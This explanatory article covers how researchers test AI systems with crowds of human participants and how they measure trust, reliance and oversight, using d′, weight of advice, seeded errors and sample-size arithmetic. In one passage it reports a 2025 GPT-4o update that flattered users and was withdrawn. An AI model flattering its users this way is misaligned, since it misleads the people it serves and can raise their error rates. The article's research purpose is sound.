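# Measuring how people use, trust and oversee AI systems with large-scale crowd tests

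## Why AI systems are tested together with people

In a crowd test of an AI system, many people, usually recruited online, do set tasks with the system while researchers record their behaviour and answers. Companies and universities run these tests to learn how people use chatbots, search tools and decision aids, and whether they notice when the output is wrong. The method draws on experimental psychology and on human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software. It complements benchmarks, the more common way of testing AI, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions with no user present.

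Testing a model alone and testing it together with people can give quite different scores. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, to language models and to people who could chat with those models. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, got 85% right by itself, while people without AI got 41%. People with GPT-4o got 70% if they went straight to the chatbot and 73% if they first tried the question alone. Both results were much better than people managed without AI, but 12 to 15 points below the model's own score.

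Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts but that a person using it then got wrong. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, a wrong one in 21%, and no clear answer in the rest, so most of the errors did not come from people ignoring a correct answer. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first message was not a close rephrasing of the question. People often asked something related but different, or left out information needed to solve the problem.

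Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to imitate someone with a problem in their head, whereas a student with a worksheet open on the screen would paste it. The solo score also depends on how the model is tested. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, as on several leaderboards, it scored only about 50% on the same questions, well below the people using it.

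Studies in other fields have also found that AI models alone can outperform people using them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Novices with access to models such as OpenAI's o3 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. In medicine, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2024 trial in which physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. An Oxford trial of medical advice to the public found a similar gap. By 2026, a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026) had found that AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, though doctors using AI still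 did not reliably beat the AI alone.

### What a test of the model alone leaves out

A benchmark supplies the whole question in clean wording and takes the model's reply as final. Users choose what to ask and how much to tell, and then they decide what to believe. That last decision can help as well as hurt. In the ChatBench group that answered each question twice, people corrected 54% of their own wrong answers after consulting the chatbot and spoiled 10% of their right ones. With the weaker of the two models, Llama-3.1-8b, they sometimes caught its mistakes: on questions about moral judgement it scored 49% alone and 72% to 74% in people's hands. (People without any AI scored 79%, so it was no help to them there.)

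Together, the two effects narrow the differences between models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points on average when each worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. A company deciding whether the larger model is worth its price would want the second figure, which it cannot work out from benchmark scores. Chang and colleagues combined the model's solo score with people's unaided score to try to predict how often users would get each question right. Their best correlation was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

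Users also change with experience. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI teammates. As they practised, their error rate in rounds where they could adopt an AI suggestion fell from 28% to 18%. A single session would have measured their error rate at only one stage of practice.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that most safety tests score single replies to single prompts and assume that all users are alike. These tests also measure what a model can do, when the concern is often how it affects people. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months and slowly comes to depend on it, though each reply could pass a content check. It calls a test static if it scores fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, and interactive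 if it follows an exchange over several turns and examines the effect on the user. By this definition, a study is still static if people only judge one reply. An automated test with simulated users can count as interactive if researchers have validated it against real users.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For false information, a capability test measures how often a model produces it. A human-interaction test measures whether people who read it come to believe it, which depends on who they are and how the product labels its output. A systemic-impact test looks for effects such as a change in public trust in the news. The team surveyed the safety tests that existed in October 2023 and found that most measured capability and that tests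 of human interaction were rare. In 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* still described the single-turn format as dominant.

Cost is a large part of why AI systems are often tested without people. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should evaluate teams of people and AI, but they concede that recruiting and measuring people is far slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. They propose using benchmarks to screen for basic ability, cheaper stand-ins for users during design, and real participants for systems close to release. They would keep tests of AI alone, which are plainly needed for systems such as self-driving cars.

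AI systems are still worth testing with people, even though people may be the weaker part of the team, because most uses still need someone to ask the question and act on the answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems, in which people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. Where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person made results worse, which is a reason to automate some tasks.

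### Samples, arms and comparisons

In a crowd test, researchers observe some people to learn about others. The target population is the group they want to draw conclusions about, such as all future users of a product or all professional overseers of a system. The sample is the people who take part. For ChatBench, the target population is roughly anyone with a question for a chatbot, and the main sample was 650 workers from Prolific, a website where people do paid studies.

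To learn whether a system makes a difference, researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of it, or to no AI at all. Each group is called an arm. If people could choose for themselves, experienced users might pick the AI more often, and their scores would partly reflect that experience. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App, compared three arms: a chatbot with minimal instructions and two versions of an agent that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agents were more likely to say they felt prepared. Because every arm had a chatbot, the trial can show how the chatbots compare with each other, but not whether any of them is better than preparing without AI.

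Researchers can assign each participant to one condition, a between-person design, or have each participant complete both, a within-person design. Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten novices without a science background alternated between AI and no AI from task to task, while 47 with a science background each worked in only one condition. The within-person design makes sense with ten people because comparing each person with themselves largely cancels out differences in ability. Its drawback is carry-over, since someone who has already worked on a question may put it to a chatbot differently. Chang and colleagues ran both designs side by side for this reason.

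### Trust, reliance and oversight

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the times of Sunday trains to his sister's town, and it lists one at 10:14. His trust is how willing he feels to depend on that answer. His reliance is whether he acts on it by leaving the house in time for that train. Oversight is monitoring the system to notice and correct its errors, which here means checking the train in the railway's own timetable.

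Trust, reliance and oversight do not always go together. A traveller who asks a chatbot for a departure time may distrust the answer but follow it anyway because he is late. Or he may check the timetable, read the weekday column by mistake and miss the chatbot's error. He has then attempted oversight, but effective oversight finds and fixes the error. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so never believing the chatbot is as much a failure as always believing it.

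An experiment with questions from the American law-school entrance test shows why researchers measure people's trust in an AI separately from how well they judge its answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a language model gave the highest trust ratings of any group. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers. They also caught more of its wrong answers than any other group, but still only 47.5%, which researchers could not have learned from the trust ratings alone.

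### The steps of a crowd test

*HINT*, a 2022 framework by Chen, Schnabel and colleagues, sets out a sequence of steps for testing AI features on crowds before release. ChatBench followed much the same sequence.

Researchers first choose a task and a population. The task needs a right answer or another way to score performance, so that they can tell whether the AI helped. Chang and colleagues screened their questions for errors and kept 396. They included few college-level questions because, in pilot runs, most people found these so hard that they accepted the chatbot's first answer without much conversation. Researchers then need an interface, which can be a prototype with the AI's outputs computed in advance, as long as it supports the task and logs what people do.

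Researchers usually recruit participants through a site such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. ChatBench paid $5 plus ten cents per correct answer to give participants some incentive to answer correctly. Participants then complete a tutorial so that confusion about the interface doesn't distort the results.

After that, participants work without AI for a while. In ChatBench, they answered three questions alone before nine with the chatbot. Skipping this round would save money but can make the results misleading. In the HINT trials, a group with a better AI finished about as accurate as another group. The round without AI showed that the group with the better AI had started out markedly worse, and so had gained more. Without that round, the better AI would have seemed to make no difference.

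In the round with AI, the software records what people type, accept and change. Participants also answer questions about what a log cannot record, such as how much effort the task took or whether they would use the system again. Chang and colleagues asked participants before each question how confident they were, and at the end whether they had seen the chatbot make mistakes.

Researchers then exclude invalid data. ChatBench's main analysis left out people who did not finish or who failed an attention check, an easy question that identifies people who are not reading. Chen and colleagues kept 313 of 400 participants, and the people they dropped included those who did not find the target in any session of a search task. Such a rule needs care, because someone who fails every time may be inattentive or may be a user for whom the system does not work.

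The last step is to compare the arms with each other and with the round without AI. Chang and colleagues had preregistered their main comparisons, meaning they filed the plan beforehand, so they could not search for the most striking result afterwards.

### How crowd tests compare with other methods

A developer has other ways to find out how an AI feature performs. An offline test runs the model on stored data. In a laboratory study, a researcher watches a few people work and can ask them why they acted as they did. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to some of its real users and compares their behaviour with the other users' behaviour.

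| Method | Cost to run | Scale | Realism | Risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline model test | Low | High | No user takes part | None |
| Laboratory study | High | Low | Set tasks, under observation | Low |
| Crowd test | Medium | Medium | Set tasks on a working prototype | Low |
| A/B test | Medium | High | Real users with their own aims | High |

The ratings for cost, scale and risk come from Chen and colleagues, who were recommending a crowd method and offered the ratings as a rough sketch. The risk in an A/B test is high because failures affect real users. Chen and colleagues want crowd tests early, while a feature is still easy to change. Kulveit and colleagues would use real participants only for systems near release, which costs less but means that some problems are found late.

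A realistic test can still measure the wrong thing. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users, and soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the A/B tests seemed to show that the few users who tried the model liked it. The newsletter Interconnects notes that those A/B tests tracked engagement time and thumbs up or down. Some expert testers had sensed that something was off, and Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over these testers. People often enjoy flattery, so a crowd test that asked only whether they liked the replies would have done no better. A crowd test could have caught the problem by giving people tasks with known answers and checking whether they made more mistakes with the flattering version.

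Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly match methods to questions in *Reality Check*. Developers can use a benchmark to measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but they need studies of actual use to learn whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work.

Developers also use crowds for jobs that are easy to confuse with crowd tests. One is rating models. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, visitors vote for the model reply they prefer, and the votes rank the models. A visitor may have a long conversation before voting, but the vote records only a preference, not whether the visitor learned anything true or finished a task. Another is finding faults, where testers try to crash an app or talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. For this job, one ingenious tester can be more useful than many ordinary ones, and it hardly matters whether the testers resemble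 the public. A crowd test needs ordinary people because it measures how they use a system, including when they ask muddled questions and believe wrong answers.

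## How trust, reliance and oversight are measured

In a crowd test, researchers can ask people how much they trust an AI system and how confident they are. They can also record whether people accept, edit or check its output and how long they spend on it, and they can measure how many errors people catch and how accurate their final answers are. Most experiments collect more than one of these kinds of data. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them also collected ratings, most often of people's confidence in their own decisions.

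Ratings are quick to collect and are the only direct way to find out how willing someone feels to depend on a system, but they are a poor guide to how well people use it. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice raised people's confidence but lowered the share of questions they answered correctly by about 18 percentage points, so confidence ratings alone would have made the advice look helpful. Higher stakes reduced the rise in confidence by a little under a quarter and made no clear difference to the loss of accuracy.

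Records of what people do can also mislead. Someone who sends a chatbot ten messages may be testing its answer or handing over the whole job. *Offloading Score* (2026) tries to address this by comparing people's coding work with an estimate of how the work would have gone without AI. The resulting score had a correlation of 0.37 with the experimental condition each person was in. The correlation was 0.17 for the share of time people spent using AI, and about zero for both the number of times they used it and how mentally demanding they said the work was.

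### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) divide oversight in much the same way in *Looks Fine to Me*. Participants in their experiment wrote short programs with a coding agent, an AI system that edits code directly. In some tasks, the researchers had deliberately put a mistake, called a seeded error, in the agent's code.

Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. After each task, participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running their own tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the seeded error.

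In one task, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Both tests count as behavioural oversight, but a person who runs the second must still understand the result and correct the code. Perceived oversight can be high even when people fail to correct an error. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left a hidden error unfixed.

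Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a broader standard, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Meeting this standard takes more than spotting errors. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. Participants in a crowd test usually have a working override button, so a good score does not show that an overseer in a real office, with a queue of cases and a manager who dislikes delays, could act after spotting the same error.

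These distinctions matter for regulation because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer is trained and that a stop button exists. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and see whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it without catching any errors. The experiment measures whether oversight works, but it is expensive, and its result may not apply to another workplace.

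### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice. Participants make an estimate, see the AI's estimate and then give a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a woman thinks a house is worth $300,000, an AI system says $340,000, and she settles on $330,000. She has moved $30,000 of the $40,000 difference towards the advice, so she gave it a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, treats 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. That makes sense if the person and the adviser are about equally accurate, but a much more accurate adviser deserves more weight.

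The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it then divides by zero. A small gap between the two can also inflate the result. If the woman had started at $339,000 and ended at $345,000, her weight of advice would be 6. Some researchers use absolute differences, but then someone who moves away from the advice gets the same score as someone who moves the same distance towards it.

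*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with these problems in two ways. One is to drop rounds with a gap of less than five units and cut the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. This makes people who moved away from the advice look as if they had merely ignored it. The other is to find a single weight, w, for all the rounds together, so that

final estimate − first estimate ≈ w × (AI's estimate − first estimate)

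with the smallest possible squared error. A round with no gap then does no harm, and rounds with wide gaps count most. Under either method, the weight shows how much the advice influenced people and not whether it deserved to.

### Reliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong

For choices between separate answers, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is the better measure of influence, since people often reach the same answer as the AI on their own. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right.

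To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers split the disagreements by who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

For example, suppose a student disagrees with an AI system on 30 questions. The AI is right on 18 of them, and she switches to its answer on 12 of those. She is right on the other 12, but switches to the AI's wrong answer on 3. Her relative AI reliance is 12/18, or 67%, and her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. If she had switched on 15 questions at random, her switch fraction would still have been 50%, but the other two figures would have fallen to about 50%.

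*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides how often people follow right advice by how often they follow wrong advice. For the student, this ratio is 67% divided by 25%, or about 2.7. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a ratio of 1.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten analysed reliance in this way. Another ten used an older approach, which compares only the AI's answer with the person's final answer. Under this approach, every wrong answer that matches the AI's counts as over-reliance, even if the person would have given it anyway. The remaining two tested whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

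All measures of switching require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. This makes people think about the question first, which many chatbot users do not do. In ChatBench, however, trying the question first made little difference to accuracy on high-school mathematics.

A more basic objection is that grading reliance by outcome depends on hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) imagines a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. The person would be sensible to accept all of the AI's answers. Yet a researcher who grades by outcome would count accepting the one wrong answer in 100,000 as over-reliance, even if nothing set that case apart. The paper proposes grading the strategy instead, so that accepting the advice is appropriate whenever the AI is expected to do better than the person.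 This is fairer to the person, but researchers studying oversight still need the outcome, because errors do the same damage whether or not anyone could have spotted them.

### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

Two reviewers can agree with an AI system equally often and still differ in accuracy. Suppose the system marks 100 expense claims as allowed or not allowed and gets 20 of them wrong. There are only two possible answers, so an override always switches an answer between right and wrong. Reviewers A and B each override 20 answers, so both agree with the AI on 80 claims. A overrides 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, and ends with 72 + 12 = 84% accuracy. B chooses 20 answers at random, which on average include 4 wrong ones and 16 right ones, and ends with 64 + 4 = 68%.

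*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. In the expense example, a reviewer with an 80% agreement rate could be right anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several rules of thumb, including that reliance is excessive if people accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. If reviewers A and B both accept 80% of the answers of a system that is 80% accurate, both pass, whether or not the answers they accept are correct. The problem also occurs in practice. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies and found up to 81% alignment with the AI, but the clinicians' reliance was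 not always equally appropriate.

The agreement rate becomes even less informative as AI systems improve. If the system is right on 98 claims in 100, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, while someone who clicks "approve" without reading agrees 100% of the time. In a batch with no errors, both agree with it every time.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying oversight with signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology. The model starts from the hit rate, H, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

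The model assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression that it may be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides an output when the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

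d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to override and negative when the reviewer is ready to override.

Reviewer A has a hit rate of 12/20 = 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 8/80 = 0.10. The z values are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. The table also includes reviewer C, who overrides nearly everything, and reviewer D, who approves everything.

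| Reviewer | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Agreement with AI | Final accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 84% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 68% | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 19 of 20 | 76 of 80 | 5% | 23% | 0 | −1.6 |
| D | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100% | 80% | not defined | not defined |

C is by far the best reviewer if the score counts only errors caught. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that such a score rewards suspicion. Their own test of how well people work with AI includes true but surprising statements alongside the errors, and also scores whether people leave the true ones alone.

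Reviewer D has no d′ because z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1. Peh and colleagues use a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of outputs before calculating each rate. This correction can mislead when errors are few. D checked nothing but gets a d′ of about 0.5 because there were fewer wrong answers than right ones. Researchers should therefore report the hit and false-alarm rates as well.

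Sensitivity and criterion help to explain why oversight fails. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people accepted more wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence, and rejected more right advice when it expressed low confidence. A shifting criterion would produce this pattern even if people's sensitivity, their ability to tell good advice from bad, stayed the same. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides people's losses into those from following the AI too often or too seldom and those from failing to tell cases apart. If reviewer B cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, B's best policy is to approve everything, and the random overrides lower accuracy by 12 points.

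The accuracy figures hold only if overriding a wrong answer makes it right. When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can spot a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. If only half of A's 12 replacements were right, A's final accuracy would be 78%, lower than D's, although A's d′ would be unchanged. A study should therefore record both whether people noticed an error and whether they fixed it.

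### Seeded errors and vigilance

Researchers cannot calculate a hit rate unless they know which outputs were wrong. In everyday work nobody has a complete list of errors, because some go unnoticed. Real errors may also be too rare for a precise measurement. With two errors in 100 outputs, a reviewer's hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Seeding, which means planting known errors in the outputs, solves both problems because researchers know where the errors are and can choose how many to include.

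The seeded errors should resemble the ones the system makes. Peh and colleagues use omissions and claims that the source does not support, both of which are common in machine-written summaries. They first told the model to state a falsehood about the participant's materials, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planned error. They now use a separate program to insert errors after the model has replied.

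How often errors occur also changes how people ought to behave. In signal detection theory, a reviewer should override an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Each cost is how much worse it is to act wrongly than correctly on that kind of output. If the costs are equal, β is 4 when 20% of outputs are wrong and 49 when 2% are. When 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with A's sensitivity who wants only to maximise accuracy should catch about 9 of the errors and override about 4 right answers, for an accuracy of 85%. When only 2% are wrong, the same reviewer should override so rarely that they catch only about 4% of the errors. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong but the cost of a miss is ten times that of a false alarm,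 the reviewer should catch about 18 of the errors, even though this means overriding about 35 right answers.

A low hit rate when errors are rare is thus not always a sign of carelessness. But people's attention also fades when a system keeps getting things right. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described checking the AI's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. In their coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Researchers would also need the false-alarm rate to tell whether participants became less able to spot errors or merely less inclined to look for them.

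If a fifth of the outputs in a test contain seeded errors, participants soon learn to be suspicious, and they may catch far more errors than they would at work, where one output in fifty is wrong. With a large crowd, researchers can keep the error rate realistic. If 200 people each review 50 outputs with one seeded error among them, the researchers still have 200 chances to see whether someone catches an error. They learn the average hit rate this way, but almost nothing about any one person's. They can also randomly assign people to groups with different error rates and measure how much the rate affects the share of errors people catch.

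### Ranges and sets of answers

Some AI systems show their uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. A common method, conformal prediction, guarantees that on average a chosen share of these sets, such as 90%, will contain the right answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call the relationship between this guarantee and people's goals murky. For example, a doctor wants to know whether the set for a particular patient contains the right diagnosis, but the guarantee applies only to the average over all patients.

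Agreement with the AI is an even weaker measure when the AI offers several labels than when it gives a single answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared people who labelled images using the AI's ten most likely labels with people who used a conformal set. On familiar kinds of image, about 95% of those with the ten labels and 90% of those with a set always chose from what the AI offered. On unfamiliar kinds, this fell to 25% and 48%. Whether people were right to look elsewhere depends on whether the AI had offered the correct label. Researchers therefore need to measure how often people choose a label outside the set when the correct one is missing, how often they choose from the set when it includes the correct label, and how often those who choose from it then pick correctly.

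In some systems, people must choose from the AI's set of options. Sterz and colleagues point to research in which this restriction improved accuracy on certain tasks. Choosing from the set counts as agreeing with the AI, so people in these systems always agree and only their accuracy is worth measuring.

An AI system might give a numerical estimate as a range, such as a house price between $320,000 and $360,000. Calculating the weight of advice from the midpoint alone would treat a narrow range and a very wide one as the same advice. A better test would give different people ranges with the same midpoint but different widths. If people understand the ranges, those shown narrower ones should move their own estimates further toward the midpoint.

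### Tasks with no agreed right answer

Nearly all of these measures require a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that the measures come mostly from classification tasks, where people accept or reject advice that is either right or wrong, and that researchers have done little to adapt them to generative AI. They are hard to apply to an essay or a travel plan, which can be good in many ways and has no single right answer.

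Researchers can measure how much advice influences people, even when nobody knows the best choice, by varying the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people choose a pension portfolio, see an AI recommendation and may then revise their choice. Some get an aggressive recommendation and others a conservative one, with or without a written rationale. If people given the aggressive advice end up with riskier portfolios than people given the conservative advice, the advice influenced their choices.

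When people write text with an AI's help, researchers can measure how similar the final answer is to what the AI wrote. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) did this for open-ended plans. When people had asked for advice, 53% of their plans were more than 80% similar to the AI's, compared with 5% when they had declined it. The 5% is a useful baseline because two sensible plans for the same problem will share some content anyway. But high similarity could mean either that someone copied the plan without thinking or that they read it closely and found nothing to change.

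*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of overreliance in how people interact with the chatbot, on the grounds that nobody can design an outcome measure for every task. Researchers still need some tasks with known errors to learn which behaviors are associated with missing those errors.

Oversight is harder to measure when it concerns fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions, which a system cannot satisfy all at once, so an overseer who corrects an output that is unfair by one definition may make it unfair by another. The hit rate therefore depends on which definition the researchers chose, and they should state it before the test.

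Many open-ended tasks have parts that are clearly right or wrong. For example, there is no single best plan for a weekend in Rome, but any plan that includes a museum visit on a day the museum is closed has a mistake in it. Researchers can insert errors like this and measure how many people catch them, without judging the rest of the plan.

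## What sampling theory says about users whose traits are unknown

Suppose 60% of the people in a crowd test catch a seeded error. The developer wants to know how many future users would catch it, and those users differ in patience, reading skill, experience with chatbots and many other traits that nobody has measured. With sampling theory, the part of statistics about learning about a population from a sample, researchers can use chance to balance these traits without knowing them. Most crowd tests, however, use chance only to decide which version of the system each participant gets, not who takes part.

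### Random sampling and random assignment

In random sampling, every member of the target population has a known chance of selection, usually an equal one. The sample then tends to have about the same proportions of impatient people and poor readers as the population, and the same holds for traits the researchers never thought of. Within the study, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the AI system and not differences between the people in each group.

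Arms with few participants can still differ by chance. Suppose 30% of participants habitually check what a chatbot tells them, though the researchers don't know it. The share of checkers will typically differ between two arms by about 14 percentage points if each arm has 20 people, and by about 5 points if each has 200. The usual margins of error allow for these imbalances, so researchers don't have to find out who the checkers are.

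Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies of language models. Fifteen of the studies were randomised trials, but the researchers mostly used convenience sampling, recruiting whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted invitations. Recruitment websites also narrow the sample. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accepted only American adults on Prolific with at least 100 earlier submissions and a 90% approval rating. Such rules exclude careless workers, but also anyone new to online tasks.

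When an AI system helps some people more than others, its average benefit depends on who uses it. Suppose a feature raises accuracy by 5 points for people who check its answers and by 15 points for people who do not. If 60% of the sample are checkers, the average gain in the test will be 9 points. If only 30% of future users are checkers, their average gain will be 12 points. Random assignment makes 9 points a fair estimate for the people in the test, but a larger sample recruited in the same way would only estimate that 9-point gain more precisely, not the 12-point gain for future users.

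Paskov and colleagues call the two requirements internal validity (whether a study correctly identifies cause and effect among its participants) and external validity (whether the effect holds for other people and settings). One of their experts expected complete novices to gain little from AI because they would not know how to use it, but thought the same people might do well after six months of learning. An internally valid trial on novices could therefore be a poor guide to how much users will gain from AI a year later.

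A convenience sample still gives the right estimate of an effect if the effect is about the same for everyone, or if the traits that change it are as common in the sample as in the population. The sample doesn't have to be representative in every other trait. For example, the share of people who catch an error depends on every trait that affects error-catching, but the difference in that share between two versions of a warning label depends only on traits that change how people respond to the label. Comparisons between arms are therefore usually safer to generalise than scores within one arm.

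### Margins of error

If researchers drew many random samples of the same size, the averages would vary from sample to sample. The standard error measures how much:

standard error of an average = σ ÷ √n

Here n is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of their individual scores. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ cannot exceed 0.5. A random sample of 1,000 people therefore has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however varied the population is and whatever hidden traits cause the variation. The size of the population hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it.

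A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people. An interval calculated this way will contain the true value in 95% of random samples.

A random sample is also likely to include types of people that nobody knew about. If a type makes up a share s of the population, the probability that a sample of n people contains none of them is (1 − s)ⁿ. In a sample of 300, this probability is about 5% for a type that makes up 1% of the population. The sample would contain three such people on average, enough for researchers to notice something odd but far too few to measure how people of that type behave.

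None of this covers people the recruitment method cannot reach. Suppose 50% of participants from an online panel catch an error, and people like them make up 70% of the target population. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the rate in the whole target population could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Testing a million panel members would leave that range unchanged, although the reported confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing.

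For two equal arms with N people in total, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 2σ ÷ √N. With 400 people and σ at 0.5, it is 5 percentage points. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The true effect then has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (Gelman 2018, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual level, and the other 0.84 puts four in five estimates past that threshold.

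The smallest difference that a study of 400 people can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 5 = 14 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference half as large, 7 points, takes four times as many people, or 1,600. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With two equal arms and a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

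*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95% power for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. For 95% power, the true effect must be about 3.6 standard errors in size, compared with 2.8 for 80% power, which requires about 65% more participants. The paper also recommends making the sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

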